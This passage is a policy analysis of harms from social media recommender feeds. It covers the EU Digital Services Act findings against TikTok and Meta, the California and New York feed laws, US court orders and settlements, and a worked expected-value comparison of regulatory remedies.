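The result on X is harder to explain by interest conflict. If X could have reduced polarisation while increasing time on the site, the wish to keep people there can't explain its choice of ranking. X may not have known about the alternative or looked for one. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform can sometimes benefit society without losing business. But the toxicity experiment showed that time is not the same as revenue, so the extra 19 seconds on X might not have brought in more money. Diverse Approval also reduced time on X, so the gain depended on the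 ranking.

The trial is weaker evidence about conflict between platforms and their users, because its benefits went mainly to society. Users felt no better and liked the platforms slightly less. A company that rejected Add News could argue, with some justification, that it was protecting its users' experience.

The trial also covered only desktop browsers, and most people use social media on their phones. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, just over half kept it long enough to be counted, though the team found no sign that dropping out biased the results. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because creators would make more constructive posts. But creators could also learn to imitate the features the software counts as compassion or reasoning.

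### Europe's duty to reduce risks

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the serious risks their services create. Article 38 also requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

The duty to reduce risks has the advantage of applying even when the cause of a harm is unknown. But the law relies on platforms to report their own risks, which works best when a platform has made an honest mistake. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, argues that under this approach regulators have to prove that a company broke the law without first having set clear standards, and calls for binding design rules that companies would have to prove they had met.

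The feed without profiling helps people who know they want to leave their usual feed and make the effort to switch, but not those who are content with tastes the usual feed has given them. If the harm comes from proxy error, removing profiling also means no longer trying to learn what a person values.

The European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, issued several preliminary findings in 2026. Companies can reply before the Commission makes a final decision. The Commission's February announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), names infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and TikTok's highly personalised recommender. According to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*, the Commission found TikTok's time-management tools ineffective because users can easily dismiss them. It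 wants TikTok to disable features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective screen breaks and adapt the recommender. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* that the Commission made similar findings in July about autoplay and infinite scroll on Facebook and Instagram.

A third finding, in November, directly concerns TikTok's ranking. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission says repeated exposure to content about sadness or body image can damage mental health. All three diagnoses fit this description, but the Commission doesn't need to choose between them because it judges the harm by its effect on health, not by what users want.

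TikTok disputes the findings. In February, a spokesperson called the Commission's account "categorically false", according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026). In November, the company said it had a strong record of protecting users and gave them direct control over what they see.

Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. TikTok's parent, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion. Even that might not deter a company if cases move slowly. Suppose a feature adds profit worth 2% of turnover each year and a case takes three years. The feature will have earned 6% of a year's turnover by then, so the largest possible fine would only cancel the gain. If the chance of that fine is one in two, the company can expect to profit by keeping the feature until the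 case ends. An order to remove the feature would at least stop further gains, so when the cause is an interest conflict, the speed of the case may matter more than the size of the fine.

### Feed laws in California and New York

California's SB 976 bars platforms from giving minors a feed personalised from their past behaviour unless a parent consents. It also sets a default limit of one hour a day on a minor's feed and requires platforms to assess users' ages by 2027 (Stanciuc, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, 2026). On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused a request by Meta, TikTok and YouTube to block key parts of the law. He refused again later that month (Law360, *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*). By September, Meta and Google were asking a federal appeals court to stop the state from enforcing the law (MediaPost, *California Battles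 Google, Meta Over Restrictions On Recommendations*, 2026).

California then went further in September, when the governor signed a law that bars social media companies from offering teenagers personalised accounts with addictive features (Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids*).

New York passed a similar law in 2024 and published detailed rules in July 2026. The rules restrict feeds that draw on a child's earlier likes or engagement and forbid notifications to minors between midnight and six in the morning, as Vielkind (2026) reports in *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January*. Parents can permit these features. The rules take effect on 25 January 2027 unless a court blocks them, which the trade group NetChoice asked a federal judge to do in November (*NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026)).

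Both laws treat personalisation as the source of the harm. That approach suits preference shaping best, because a child who never has a personalised feed can't acquire tastes from one. It may also work better for new users than for existing ones, because a 16-year-old who has spent three years on an algorithmic feed will switch to a chronological one full of accounts the algorithm suggested.

If proxy error is the cause, removing personalisation is a crude remedy. In the Twitter audit, users mainly disliked the political tweets that the ranking selected, so a better ranking might have served them better than no ranking. If interest conflict is the cause, the laws remove one way to hold a child's attention, but advertising revenue still depends on that attention. The platform will still gain from any lawful design that keeps the child there, although California's daily limit caps that gain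 for children whose parents leave the limit on.

### Orders and settlements in the US cases

In August 2026, Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico compared the psychological harm that Meta's platforms cause children to pollution from factories. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that he limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month and required warnings on the platforms. *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the measures cover five years. They apply only to children in New Mexico, and the order set no deadline for introducing them. Meta said it would appeal.

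The pollution comparison implies a conflict of interest, since a factory pollutes because it doesn't pay for the damage. Economists usually recommend charging for each unit of pollution, but the order caps the time children spend. The cap of ninety hours a month, or three hours a day, still allows a lot of regretted viewing, and it counts an hour of guitar lessons the same as an hour of outrage clips.

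Meta's settlement with 47 states later that month, in which the company admitted no wrongdoing, also relies on limits and defaults. *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired* (Shahid, 2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, which only a parent can change, and a block on access between midnight and 6 a.m. Teenagers can also choose a feed without personalisation. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) also lists prompts to take a break and hidden like counts, and quotes a Stanford researcher who points out that the deal does not change infinite scroll.

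The settlement probably does little to change Meta's incentives. Meta takes in the $17.1 billion it owes about every 26 days and will pay it over a decade (Siegler, 2026, *Meta's Poke on the Wrist*). That is roughly 0.7% of its current revenue each year. A fixed sum also doesn't change how much an extra minute of viewing is worth to Meta. The payment affects future decisions mainly by making Meta expect to pay again if the harm continues, and many other claims are still going ahead.

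Meta will withhold about $5.3 billion of its settlement with state attorneys general until YouTube and TikTok adopt some of the same changes and each contribute a similar sum (Calvert 2026, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*). Meta will also tighten its limits if rivals accept equivalent rules. One economic argument for common rules is that users who saw fewer toxic posts on three platforms moved much of their time to other sites. But Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose rules on its competitors. Under a similar term in TikTok's settlement with Alabama, the state receives $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle.

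### A decision with numbers

Suppose a regulator thinks the chance that a harm comes from proxy error is 45%, from interest conflict 35% and from preference shaping 20%. The table gives invented benefits and costs over five years, in the same units, and assumes for now that only one diagnosis is right.

| Remedy | Benefit if proxy error | Benefit if interest conflict | Benefit if preference shaping | Cost | Expected net benefit |
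|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better measure | 100 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 42.5 |
| Liability | 20 | 100 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| Resets and exposure limits | 10 | 10 | 100 | 20 | 8 |

For the better measure, the expected net benefit is

0.45 × 100 + 0.35 × 10 + 0.20 × 20 − 10 = 42.5

If the regulator has to act today with one remedy, it should require the better measure. It could instead spend 5 units on a test that takes a year. A perfect test would let it choose the right remedy each time, for a net benefit of 90, 60 or 80, which averages 77.5 at these probabilities. If costs and benefits are spread evenly over the five years, waiting a year loses a fifth of them, and the result is

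0.8 × 77.5 − 5 = 57

Testing first is therefore better than acting now, and would be even if the test took nearly two years. But real tests make mistakes. Suppose the test gives the right diagnosis 70% of the time and each wrong one 15% of the time, and the regulator acts on the result. Testing first then yields only 36.4, which is worse than acting now. The test has to be right about 79% of the time for testing first to be the better choice.

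The regulator could also require the better measure now, run the test during the first year, and then switch to whichever remedy the test supports.

| Plan | With a perfect test | With a test that is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the better measure now and never test | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| Test for a year, then act | 57 | 36.4 |
| Adopt the better measure now, test meanwhile, then switch if necessary | 65.5 | 44.9 |

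The third plan does best in both columns, provided that the first remedy is easy to reverse and doesn't interfere with the test. A platform can change its ranking weights in a day and keep a random group on the old ranking for comparison. A new liability law is harder to undo, and a reset may permanently erase data. If the recommender is shaping preferences, waiting has a drawback that the table leaves out, because tastes keep changing during the test and some of the evidence disappears.

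Testing is worth less to a regulator who is already fairly sure of the cause. If the chance of proxy error were 90% and the remaining 10% were split evenly between the other two causes, adopting the better measure at once would yield 81.5, while waiting a year for a perfect test would yield 65.4.

Mixed causes change the answer more. Suppose a better measure and liability together deliver the larger of their two benefits under each diagnosis. The pair costs 50 and yields 36, less than the better measure alone. But some platforms, like the one that both weighed revenue and misread value, may improve only if both change at once. If the pair is worth 100 in that case and either remedy alone is worth nothing, a 10% chance of it is enough to make the pair the better choice. Since mixed causes are probably common, a package is often safer than the single remedy that looks best when mixed causes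 are ignored.

### Remedies that help under several diagnoses

A long-run holdout experiment, with published results and access for outside researchers, would help whichever diagnosis is correct. The platform would randomly assign perhaps 1% of new accounts to a feed that doesn't rank by engagement, and keep them there for years. Outside researchers would choose the survey questions, and the platform would report use and revenue for both groups. If the holdout group got more value from its feed and brought in as much revenue, the platform could correct its ranking without losing money. If the group got more value but brought in less revenue, better measures would not be enough, and the law would have to change the platform's incentives. If the two groups rated the same unfamiliar posts differently, that would suggest their tastes had changed.

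Facebook has shown some users almost no ads since 2013, so a large platform can run a group like this for a long time. But the people in it may get a worse feed for years, and researchers would need to protect participants' data. The law would have to require the experiment itself, because if companies only had to publish existing tests, they might stop running ones that could embarrass them.

Existing arrangements are only a partial solution. Under the Meta settlement, an independent auditor can see raw data and internal documents, but most of its recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so the public is unlikely to see the data. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms, but this doesn't let them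 assign users to a different feed.

Sending fewer and more relevant notifications may also help under more than one diagnosis. It interrupts people less and gives them fewer cues for habitual use. On Facebook, it also increased use after a year, so a platform with a conflict of interest might accept the change.

### Speech, cost and the freedom to choose

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the United States Supreme Court treated platforms' moderation of content as protected expression. Judge Davila held that personalisation is different. He reasoned that a platform makes a value judgement when it bans posts about self-harm, but only a prediction when it shows cat videos to people likely to watch them. He called the personalised feed a "mirror" of users' perceived interests.

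That reasoning protects California's law but would probably not protect a law requiring a ranking like Stray's, because an order to promote compassionate posts and demote outrage would dictate which speech a platform favours. Measures that act on content may therefore have to come from platforms or from users who choose them, while rules about time limits, notifications or holdout groups are easier to defend. The mirror comparison also fits proxy error better than preference shaping, since a feed that reflects users' "perceived" interests could easily be wrong about them, whereas changing those interests is not much like mirroring them.

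The objection on behalf of users is harder to answer, because it doesn't depend on whether the company is speaking. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mackey (2026) argues in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights* that the law stops teenagers from receiving recommended posts by other users. A lonely teenager may find a supportive community only because a recommender suggested it. Settlements raise a related problem because, Keller argues, they let governments obtain through private deals what the constitution would stop them from requiring by law, without giving the affected users a chance to object.

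Meta says that California's restrictions would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable", according to MediaPost's *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations* (2026). Companies have reason to exaggerate such effects, but people do use feeds less when they are less personalised, and some of that lost use was probably worthwhile. The restrictions also affect adults, because a platform can't treat children differently without checking everyone's age. New York will require large platforms to use outside age-checking systems. One provider told Vielkind that it scans a person's face or looks up where they have used their email address.

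The cause of the harm partly determines how much weight users' freedom to choose deserves. If people value what they watch, a viewing limit is a loss to them. If they watch on impulse, a limit they set in advance may serve them better than the choices they make while watching. If the feed has shaped their tastes, their present choices are weaker evidence of what is good for them, but that doesn't give a regulator the right to choose for them.

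Limits that people set for themselves avoid much of this difficulty. In the phone experiment, most people who could set their own daily limits kept them tight enough to restrict their use. A platform could offer the same control over what the feed shows, letting users ask for fewer outrage clips and making them wait a day to reverse that choice. But users who are content with a harmful feed would not use this control.
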